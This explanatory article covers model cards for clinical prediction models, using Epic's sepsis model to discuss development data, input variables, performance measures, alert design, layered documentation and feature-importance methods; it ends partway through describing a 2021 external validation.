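# Model Cards for Clinicians: Disclosing the Inputs, Populations and Conditions of Use of Clinical Prediction Models

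## What a model card is and what it can tell a clinician

A model card is a short document in which the developer of a machine-learning model describes what the model does, what data it takes in, whose records were used to build it, how well it performs, and when people should and should not use it. In medicine, the model is usually a clinical prediction model, which uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a disease. Many hospitals run such models inside their electronic health record software. Epic, a vendor of this software that held 42% of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, supplies models that predict sepsis, deterioration on the ward, and readmission within 30 days.

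Clinicians usually see a prediction model's output as a number in a chart or a pop-up alert. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses in Chicago who worked with Epic's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Six of the ten viewed the tool favorably, but interviewees complained that the alert gave no clear reason for firing and that they could not reopen it after closing it. One nurse said this made it harder to discuss a patient with the doctors.

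*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports a second set of interviews, with 20 physicians and nurses who used a different sepsis model at a community hospital. Some of them wrongly believed that the model checked measurements against fixed cutoffs, as the hospital's older alert had done. They still used the model, and they did not expect an explanation of its logic in a single case to change their decisions. But one emergency physician wanted to know "the population it was derived from" and whether the patients in the later tests resembled the physician's own.

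Both studies are small, and each covers one institution, but they point to two separate gaps. The Chicago nurse lacked a reason for one alert, while the emergency physician wanted facts about the model as a whole. A model card can supply those facts but not the reason for the alert, because the developer writes the card before the patient arrives.

### From past records to an alert

Developers of a prediction model should first define five things, according to *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024): the patients the model is for, the outcome it predicts, the care setting, the user, and the decision it will inform. They then gather records of past patients whose outcomes they know. These patients are the development population. From the records, developers choose the input variables, the patient data the model will use to compute its output. (Statisticians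 also call these predictors or covariates, and machine-learning engineers call them features.) The inputs must be limited to information that staff would already have at the time of prediction. An algorithm then searches for the way of combining the inputs that best reproduces the known outcomes. The last step is to test the model, ideally with an external validation, which is a test on patients from another place or time.

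Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025, illustrates these terms in a real product. Epic first developed it on data from three health systems. Its inputs cover age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Epic began with 900 candidate variables and kept 66 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The outcome was sepsis under a definition that requires, among other things, orders for a body fluid culture and antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict something that depends partly on what clinicians do, which a reader of the card would want to know.

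A model's development population can also change while its product name stays the same. Before testing the model, Dutta and colleagues retrained it on about 250,000 encounters from their own system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. A card describing only Epic's original three health systems would omit the patients whose data were used for retraining.

Inputs can matter just as much. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name this as one possible reason for its poor results in outside tests. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response adds little. Anyone with the input list could have raised this concern before the hospital switched the model on.

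Version 2 outputs a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes the alert threshold, the system notifies a clinician. Someone has to decide who receives the alert, when, on which screen and with what options for acting on it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* treats these choices as determining whether the score affects care. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation but leaves the final choice to each health system. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied across four health systems, from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

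When a model's output is a true probability, the threshold sets a medical trade-off: clinicians who act at a risk of *t* or higher accept up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each true case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. When asked for a reasonable threshold, clinicians from several countries gave answers from 5% to 40%. This calculation does not work for the sepsis score because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so its users depend on test results instead.

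### Reading the test results

Five measures appear on most cards for clinical models. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. Their results at a threshold of 25 illustrate the measures.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. It was 62%, or about 650 of the 1,049.
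- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged. It was 87.6%, which sounds high, but the remaining 12.4% of 30,902 hospitalizations comes to roughly 3,830 false alarms.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition: 650 out of about 4,480, or 14.5%. Some six alerts in seven were false.
- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
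- **Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the rates that hospitals then observe. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about one in five of them should develop the condition.

Of the five, positive predictive value comes closest to what a clinician at the bedside wants to know, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Developers like to quote AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every risk from the ovarian tumor model by 100 would make even a woman almost certain to have cancer appear safe, yet would not change the AUROC. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful", because the measure doesn't account for the harm each kind of error does.

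Measured performance also depends on whether predictions are assessed per hospitalization or per hour. The figures above count each hospitalization once, using its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset). Tuttle and colleagues also ran an hourly analysis, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to select scores. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. Both sets of figures describe the same model in the same hospitals, so a card that reports only "AUROC 0.86" omits information the reader needs.

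### The original model card

The model card format comes from outside medicine. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper written mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, with nine sections and results broken down by group. They observed that developers released models with almost no standard documentation, and that people discovered the faults only after the models were in use. In one of the paper's examples, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and went on to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

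| Section | What the developer fills in | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, model type, training algorithm, features, license, contact | Inputs |
| Intended use | Primary uses and users, out-of-scope uses | Use |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Populations, and how staff measure the inputs |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Use |
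| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Populations |
| Training data | The same where possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Populations |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Populations |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, steps to reduce them | Inputs and use |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups, further tests, advice on use | Populations and use |

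Mitchell and colleagues give populations the most room, as expected given the problem they set out to solve. They say little about inputs. The single word "features" appears, unexplained, at the end of a line about training algorithms, and a question under ethics concerns sensitive data. Their two worked examples suggest why. One card covers a detector of smiles in photographs, and the other a detector of toxic comments. Each model takes only one kind of input, a picture or a piece of text, so its card doesn't need a list of inputs, whereas the card for a sepsis model with 66 inputs drawn from all over the chart does.

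Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardized tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and wanted outside audits as well. Their template remains the usual reference point, but Toma, Grewal and Bezemer note in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) that many models still have no card or one with little detail.

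### Input list, global importance and per-patient explanation

A developer who fills in "features" could offer any of three things, and readers often take one for another.

An input list names the variables the model uses. A clinician can see from it that the model uses, say, nurses' assessments but not the patient's appearance. The list does not show how much each variable affects the prediction.

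Global importance is how much an input variable matters to the model's predictions across all patients, and developers usually present it as a ranking. Because it describes the model as a whole, a model card can include it.

A per-patient explanation, which the software must compute separately for each patient, shows which input variables raised or lowered that patient's score. A common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), splits the difference between the patient's score and the average score into one contribution per input. For example, if the average score is 4 and the patient's is 30, the 26-point difference might consist of +12 for a fast breathing rate, +9 for low blood pressure, +8 for the white cell count and −3 for age. Averaging the size of each input's contributions over thousands of patients, ignoring their signs, gives one common measure of global importance. Age could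 rank second by that measure and still have lowered this patient's score, so a clinician cannot learn from a model card why a particular alert occurred.

Per-patient explanations also have weaknesses. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that SHAP values describe the model's arithmetic and do not identify causes of disease, and that when two inputs are closely correlated, the credit can shift from one to the other between patients or after retraining. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes structured assessments of such displays with 30 clinicians. Findings of this kind concern how clinicians interpret one patient's score, so they don't show whether a model card helps.

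### Why clinicians needed a different card

Mitchell and colleagues listed their intended readers as machine-learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organizations, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and people whom a model affects. Clinicians are not on the list, although the paper names medicine among the areas where the stakes are high. The license, model type and training algorithm can help a developer compare models, but a doctor with an alert on the screen has to decide whether to examine the patient now, and the general template lacks some of the information needed for that decision. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), a proposal for models that process clinical text, adds a section on the "clinical boundary": the role of the user, the point in the workflow at which the output should appear, the checking that a human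 must do, and what no one should ever automate. Earlier adaptations include the Model Facts label, a one-page summary for clinical staff, and the "source attributes", information about a decision-support tool that US certification rules required health record software to show until a repeal became final in October 2026.

The sepsis model again shows why it matters who a model card is written for. Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to customers, so the hospital's informatics staff can look them up. In its instructions, Epic warns that scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient's complete blood count has not come back. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could produce a reliable score. In the general template, that warning would go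 in the last of nine sections, "Caveats and recommendations", but an emergency nurse looking at a low score twenty minutes after a patient's arrival needs to see it first.

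## Choosing the readers and placing the information where they will see it

The emergency nurse looking at that low score must decide whether to trust it. The head of the department decides whether the staff should use the tool at all. The hospital's AI committee and purchasing staff decide whether to buy the product, how to test it and when to withdraw it. A single document serves them all badly, because they need different facts and have very different amounts of time to read.

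### How long each reader has

At the bedside, clinicians spend only a few seconds on an alert. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. For hospital inpatients, the median alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds, and clinicians closed two thirds of alerts in under three seconds. Safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed. Clinicians spend even less time on an alert once they are used to it. When Duke introduced a pop-up about uncontrolled blood pressure, they spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. The study covered doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, so the figures may not hold for ward nurses. The figures also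 don't show whether someone who closed an alert in two seconds had ignored it or had recognized it at once.

Readers spend longer on messages they choose to open. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. When the doctors didn't go on to the patient's record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. They went straight to the record after 28% of the alerts that only gave information, but after 55% of those that recommended a medication. Only 31 alerts recommended a medication, and they may have been more urgent, but the difference suggests that a message should point to something the reader can do.

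In its guidance on sepsis models, the US Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) groups the people who procure a system with those who deploy it, calling them all "implementers". For a model card it helps to separate them, because purchasing staff read the card before there is any local experience with the model, while the clinical lead has to deal with the alerts after it is deployed. They also differ in how long they can spend reading, since a committee can take weeks and a clinical lead can perhaps spare an hour before a department meeting.

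| Reader | Decision | Time | Facts the reader can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse or doctor | Act on this score or not | Seconds | How often an alert is right at this hospital; any reason to distrust this particular score |
| Clinical lead | Adopt the tool in the department or not | Up to an hour | Intended patients, kinds of input, missed cases and false alarms at the proposed threshold |
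| AI committee and purchasing staff | Buy, test, withdraw | Weeks | Every input, the development population, results by group, test reports, version history |

How useful a fact is depends on the reader. Nobody at the bedside can use a list of 66 inputs, but the committee's technical staff need the whole list to check whether their hospital records each item the way the model expects. A clinical lead would want to know about a questionable input, such as the antibiotics in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

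### What clinicians asked for in earlier interviews

Two studies from 2019 asked clinicians what they wanted to know about a model, and the answers seem to depend on the moment the researchers asked about. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine a model warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the doctor had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a model giving a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

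All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant variables the model used and where it might fall short, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. They expected to see how important each variable was both for the single patient and across all patients, but a model card can supply only the latter. Examples of similar past patients did not appeal to them in such hurried settings, and many worried that prediction tools would add to "alarm or click fatigue". Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that even an important variable is not worth showing if it can't change what the clinician does next, such as age when the follow-up is the same at every age. The participants already knew something about machine learning, and the models in the scenarios were hypothetical.

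In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter, Wilcox and others (2019) instead studied what doctors want to know when they are first introduced to a model. They interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind a single case, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limits, its point of view, such as whether it tends towards harsher or milder grades, and what its designers had optimized it for. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. A model card can include nearly all of this information.

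In *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, half of the physicians who tried a model for detecting artery disease in the legs found its score hard to interpret. A third wondered whether the number was a positive predictive value or another measure of certainty, and a quarter asked at what score the model recommended screening. Clinicians may not want to study the technology, though. The users of a sepsis model whom Henry and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as the model's partners without deeply understanding machine learning.

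### The 2026 study of three documentation formats

The most direct evidence on model cards comes from a Dutch study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. The clinicians worked in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology. All had come across AI tools at work, and five had experience with prediction models. The experts had developed AI for health care or helped to introduce it.

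Each interview took between 30 minutes and an hour. The interviewer first asked what information the person had received or provided in the past, and what information would be ideal. The interviewer then showed three descriptions of the same model, one at a time: a Model Card in the format of Mitchell and colleagues, a Model Facts label, and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they report a prediction model in a journal.

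Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But they found that Model Facts lacked the number of patients in the training data, the criteria for including and excluding them, and the balance between groups. TRIPOD-AI covered these better, and it felt familiar because it resembled a journal article. Some clinicians objected that they might as well read the whole article, and the experts noticed that important information was still missing because of word limits. One clinician would have chosen TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for use in the clinic. None of the formats participants preferred was sufficient alone, and Mingels and colleagues recommend combining them.

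Most participants wanted above all to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. Clinicians asked where the data came from, who was left out, and how many patients there were. They took the number of patients as a sign of reliability, but it is a rough one at best, since a very large dataset can still lack patients like theirs. The TRIPOD-AI section on "class imbalance" interested them, though they found its wording too technical. Engineers usually use the term to mean that one outcome is much rarer than another. One clinician thought it referred to disease stage, and asked whether a model trained only on N1 patients would also suit an N2 patient, whose cancer has spread further in the lymph nodes. Listing the number of patients at each stage on the card would answer this question without using the term.

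The Dutch study found surprisingly little about input variables. None of its 12 subthemes concerns the list of inputs, which came up only when experts suggested restricting what users could enter. In Toronto, all ten clinicians had asked for the relevant variables. This may be because they were imagining a score that contradicted their own judgment, while the Dutch participants were commenting on documents, though two small interview studies can't confirm this. If it is right, doctors want the inputs mainly when they disagree with the model, and the list should be easy to open from the score.

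Clinicians could work out what an AUROC means but not whether a given value was good. They preferred sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, or simply false positives and false negatives. They also wanted to know when an output was good enough to base treatment on. The experts put more weight on an uncertainty band around each prediction, which would show the borderline cases.

The two groups differed most over warnings. Experts thought it safest for the software to refuse patients outside the model's scope, or at least to show a pop-up. Clinicians were split. One wanted to leave such judgments to the doctor, because some people of 72 are fitter than their age suggests. Others expected their colleagues to click pop-ups away and forget disclaimers. The experts admitted that developers can't write good warnings alone, because people without a clinical background struggle to judge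 which limits are critical.

Sixteen interviews are enough to collect ideas but not to measure how common they are. Mingels and colleagues decided in advance to interview eight people per group instead of continuing until no new themes appeared. They invited 26 clinicians, and eight of those who declined said they lacked the time, so the sample has too few of the readers who are hardest to reach. All the clinicians worked in academic or specialized hospitals. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected the ranking. The researchers also gave each format a different layout (bullet points, running text or a table), so a participant who preferred Model Facts may have preferred its layout. Nobody used the documents while treating a patient.

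### On the alert, one click away, or in a library

Information on the alert reaches the clinician at the moment of decision and takes no effort to find. It has to be very short, and it competes with everything else on the screen. Earlier research cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found about 100 alerts a day for each critical care patient, and that up to 96% of alerts were ignored. An alert can also appear while the clinician is trying to do something else. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and dismissing whatever popped up in between.

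A nurse whose patient has a low score will also not see text on an alert, because no alert fires, so a warning about unreliable scores has to appear beside the score in the chart. Some decisions are not made at a screen. Yang (2019) found that this was true of nearly all decisions about implanting a mechanical heart pump, and therefore designed a tool that puts the prediction in the corner of the slides for the meeting where the team decides.

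Placing the card one click away keeps the screen clear and leaves room for a full page. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found this arrangement in several of the 43 published designs it reviewed, and the researchers discussed it with 12 clinicians. One orthopedic doctor said that seeing dataset details "makes me lose track in a sea of unfamiliar information". But three of the 12 suggested showing the source of the training data directly, especially whether it came from their own hospital. Sheng and colleagues also note that users of such systems tend to open explanations when their own view differs from the model's output.

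Clinicians may never click on a link. When the US regulator repealed its disclosure rule, it claimed that this had happened with the source attributes. Two thirds of the physicians who tested the artery disease model stressed keeping the number of clicks low. If the only link is on the alert, it disappears when the clinician closes the alert, which was one of the complaints about Epic's tool in Chicago. A second link beside the score in the chart would fix that.

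A separate library suits committees because it has room for long documents and old versions, and it lets purchasers compare products. CHAI keeps the details and examples of its model card in an online registry. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for structured documentation of clinical AI, published an example card for a lung disease model on a blockchain test network, where readers can look it up by its token number. A doctor in the middle of a clinic will not search a library for a card, so a hospital that keeps its only copy there is in effect writing only for the committee. More than half of the physicians who tried the artery disease tool recommended building it into the health record, and some said an outside website would be hard to fit into a busy clinic.

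### Training before first use

Training is the one time when clinicians may have half an hour to learn about a model and can ask questions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Google team prepared 20 pathologists to use an assistant for grading prostate cancer. The pathologists went through a set of slides before they began and received a short summary in each of the study's eight weeks. The slides covered the training data, what information the model did and did not receive, who had labeled the images, and where the model and general pathologists each tend to make mistakes.

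The team had already learned that standard performance measures were of little use to pathologists, who could not apply them in their work. It therefore wrote a rule for cases where the pathologist is unsure. A pathologist who hesitates between grade group 1 and grade group 2 should consider the assistant's answer carefully if that answer is 1, because the pathologist may be about to grade too high. Participants later called this the most useful part of the material.

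Yet when 17 of them gave feedback at the end, eight did not mention the rule, despite the weekly summaries. The nine who did had been more accurate when working with the assistant (78% against 72%), but the team made this comparison after the fact, and it can't show that remembering the rule caused the difference. One participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tool in use. Some bookmarked the summary so that they could return to it with one click.

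Training therefore fails mainly because staff forget it or join after the session. A clinician in the Dutch study suggested holding the session on the day doctors can start using the model. There is still little research on what such sessions should contain. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, wrote that the field lacked an understanding of how to introduce AI to users without technical backgrounds.

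### Splitting one sepsis card into three layers

Suppose that a hospital runs version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at a threshold of 25, and that its own tests gave the results that Tuttle and colleagues found in the Boston area. A two-line notice beside the score, repeated on the alert, could read:

> About 1 in 7 patients flagged at this hospital had sepsis.
> Blood count not back: this score is not yet reliable.

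The two lines total 21 words and take about five seconds to read, roughly as long as Duke's clinicians kept a safety alert open. The software should show the second line only in the first hour and only while the blood count is missing. Most readers then read only 11 words, and they don't see the warning so often that they start to ignore it.

The figure in the first line of the notice is calculated per patient because a nurse responds to a patient. The hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues would put it at only 1 in 25, and a hospital whose system repeats the alert at every high score should print that lower figure.

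| Subject | Notice | One-page card | Technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Only the missing blood count | The kinds of data used, and what the model cannot see | All 66 variables, with units, source fields and the handling of missing values |
| Patients | Nothing | Whose records Epic used; the 31,951 hospitalizations in the test | Inclusion and exclusion criteria, results by group, any local retraining |
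| Outcome | Nothing | Sepsis, under a definition that requires orders for a culture and antibiotics | The full definition, and results under other definitions |
| Performance | 1 in 7 | Misses nearly 4 in 10 sepsis cases; 6 in 7 flagged patients do not have sepsis; 1 in 25 by the hourly count | AUROC by both methods, calibration, results at other thresholds |
| Upkeep | Nothing | Date, version, person to call | Version history, monitoring plan, grounds for withdrawal |

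The one-page card is for the clinical lead and for any clinician who clicks on the notice. Its line on inputs is the hardest to write. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata". They got far better answers when they split the question in two, asking what the model leaves out that a doctor would normally consider and what it takes in that the user cannot see. For the sepsis model, the first answer would include the patient's appearance, which an experienced nurse notices from the door. The lead of an emergency department would also want to know how many patients meet the criteria for sepsis before their first reliable score, as many did at Michigan.

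The technical file belongs in the library, with a link from the card. The template in *SMART* would suit this file because it has fields for intended use, performance and monitoring plans. The template also describes the patients in the codes of OMOP, a widely used data standard, so a hospital whose records use OMOP could count how many of its own patients fit the description.

The hospital should write the file first and take the other two layers from it, so that the numbers agree. If the hospital later lowers its threshold from 25 to 20, "1 in 7" may be wrong the same day, so whoever changes the threshold should also have to update the notice.

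## Disclosing the input variables and how they drive the prediction

A technical file can list all 66 inputs of a sepsis model, but names alone give a hospital little to check. "Lactate" could mean the latest result or the highest of the day, in either of two units, and the name doesn't show what the software assumes when nobody has ordered the test. Sanmarchi, Fanconi and colleagues (2023), in *Predict, diagnose, and treat chronic kidney disease with machine learning*, reviewed 68 studies and found that 13 did not even specify their models' variables. Among studies that gave the number of inputs, it ranged from 4 to 6,624, with a median of 24.

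### What to record about each input

Besides its clinical name, each input needs five facts. The table fills them in for an invented sepsis model with only three inputs.

| | Heart rate | Lactate | Antibiotic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source in the record | Vital signs that a nurse has confirmed | Laboratory result | Doctor's order for any intravenous antibiotic |
| Time window | Latest value in the past 2 hours | Latest value in the past 24 hours | Any order in the past 24 hours |
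| Units | Beats per minute | mmol/L | Yes or no |
| If missing | The software assumes 80 | The software assumes 1.0 | Counts as no |
| Patient's state or clinician's action | State | State, but a value exists only if someone ordered the test | Action |

Units matter because laboratories can report the same input differently. Some report lactate in mg/dL, so 2.0 mmol/L appears as 18 mg/dL. If the software read that 18 as mmol/L, the invented model would give a patient with a heart rate of 110 a sepsis risk of 99.5% instead of 6.9%.

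Developers must decide how a model handles missing values, and only they can explain that decision. When Dutta and colleagues set up version 2 of Epic's model, the software treated a blank for oxygen delivery as room air and passed all other blanks to the model unchanged. The room-air assumption is sensible because nurses have little reason to chart that a patient is getting no extra oxygen. But on a ward that records oxygen in a different field, the model would treat a patient on high-flow oxygen as breathing room air. The team also had to match every input to its local equivalent, so a hospital's copy of the file needs another column listing the local field used for each input.

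The last row of the table deserves the most attention when a model is meant to warn clinicians of something they don't yet know.

### How an antibiotic order can set off the alert

The invented model first computes the log-odds of sepsis, which is the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk:

> log-odds = −4.0 + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1) + 1.2 if a clinician has ordered antibiotics

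The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds into a risk. Suppose the hospital sets the alert threshold at 15%. A patient arrives with a heart rate of 110 and no lactate result, so the log-odds are −3.1 and the risk is 4.3%. The laboratory then reports a lactate of 2.0, which raises the log-odds to −2.6 and the risk to 6.9%. The doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The order raises the log-odds to −1.4 and the risk to 19.8%, which triggers the alert.

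Nothing about the patient changed between the last two scores. The alert only repeats information the doctor has just entered. Yet if the patient did turn out to have sepsis, a test on past records would count this case as a success because the score crossed the threshold.

A clinician could foresee the problem from the list "heart rate, lactate, antibiotic order" and judge its size from the coefficients. An antibiotic order raises the prediction by the same amount as 40 extra heartbeats per minute (1.2 / 0.03) or an extra 2.4 mmol/L of lactate. Without the order, this patient's lactate would have to pass 3.7 mmol/L before the alert fired, so the model can still warn about sicker patients whom nobody has treated.

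Lactate is harder to classify. The value describes the patient, but doctors often order the test because they suspect sepsis, so the existence of a result is also informative. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) make this argument about test results in general in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*. A developer can't remove every trace of suspicion without throwing away most of the laboratory data. Orders can also be useful inputs, because a doctor may have acted on something the record lacks, such as how pale the patient looked. A model that helps a hospital plan its beds may reasonably use them. Whether an alert should use them depends on who receives it, because a pharmacist or a rapid response team may not know what the treating doctor suspects.

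### Three ways to show how much an input counts

Coefficients are the most direct measure, but only some models have them. In a logistic regression like the invented model, each coefficient gives the change in log-odds for one unit of the input, and e raised to the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. An antibiotic order multiplies the odds of sepsis by e^1.2, or 3.3. Readers can't rank inputs by their raw coefficients, because a coefficient's size depends on its input's unit. Heart rate has the smallest coefficient in the model, 0.03 per beat, but a patient's heart rate can easily be 40 beats above normal, which raises the log-odds by 1.2, as much as an antibiotic order does.

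Permutation importance works for any model. The tester measures performance on a set of patients, shuffles one input's values among them at random, and measures again:

> importance of an input = AUROC with the real values − AUROC after shuffling that input

A large drop means the model ranks patients much worse without that input. The size of the drop depends on which patients are tested, and it does not show whether the input raises or lowers the prediction or how it affected any one patient's score.

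SHAP computes its per-patient contributions by starting from the average prediction and adding the patient's inputs one at a time. An input's contribution can depend on what came before it, so the method averages over every possible order:

> contribution of an input = average, over all orders, of (prediction just after adding it − prediction just before)

If the formula only adds up its inputs and the inputs vary independently, this reduces to the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose that across the hospital the average heart rate is 85, the average lactate is 1.4, and one patient in ten has an antibiotic order, and that a typical patient's heart rate differs from the average by 12 beats per minute and their lactate by 0.5 mmol/L. The middle column below then shows each input's contribution, in log-odds, for the patient who set off the alert.

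| Input | Coefficient | Contribution to this patient's score | Average size of contribution, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.03 per beat | +0.75 | 0.36 |
| Lactate | 0.5 per mmol/L | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| Antibiotic order | 1.2 | +1.08 | 0.22 |

The antibiotic order contributes most to this patient's score but ranks last across all patients, because nine in ten have no order. A card that showed only the global ranking would therefore put the main input behind this alert at the bottom. Permutation importance could well rank it first, since nearly all patients with sepsis get antibiotics and shuffling the orders would disrupt the model's ranking of patients by risk. Both lists would be correct, so a card should name the measure it uses.

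**Correlated inputs** distort all three measures. If doctors at this hospital always order blood cultures and antibiotics together, and the developer includes both orders as candidate inputs, a formula with a weight of 1.2 for antibiotics and 0 for cultures predicts the same risks as one with 0.6 for each. Some fitting methods tend to keep one order and drop the other, while others split the weight between them. Splitting it produces two modest entries where there should be one large one. Each order gets half the SHAP contribution, and shuffling one removes only part of the signal because the other is still in place.

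Some versions of SHAP combine input values without regard to their correlations, so they run the model on patients who don't exist, such as one given antibiotics but no culture. Versions that respect the correlations can assign importance to an input the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. Developers can avoid much of this by measuring the importance of inputs in groups. Shuffling all clinicians' orders as a block shows how much the model depends on them, however it divides the weight among them. This requires first marking which inputs record clinicians' actions.

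Even a perfect importance measure would not identify causes. An antibiotic order raises the invented model's score, although antibiotics treat the infection. A nurse who read the ranking as a list of things to correct would cancel the order, which would lower the score but harm the patient. A high heart rate is likewise a sign of sepsis, and slowing the heart with a drug would lower the score without treating the infection.

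### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of hospitals ran a model with the same weakness as the invented one. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as a penalized logistic regression, which is the same type of formula, fitted by a method that holds its coefficients close to zero. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the company had studied hundreds of candidate variables and settled on 50. She listed laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses, past visits, and medication orders, which included orders for antibiotics.

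The outcome in the development data depended on the same behavior. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis by the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict an event defined by a doctor's order, using data that could include such orders.

The Michigan researchers who tested the model wrote that "only limited information is publicly available about the model's performance", as quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses at Michigan had complained of too many alerts, and that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic.

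#### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUROC was 0.63 when counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis, while Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

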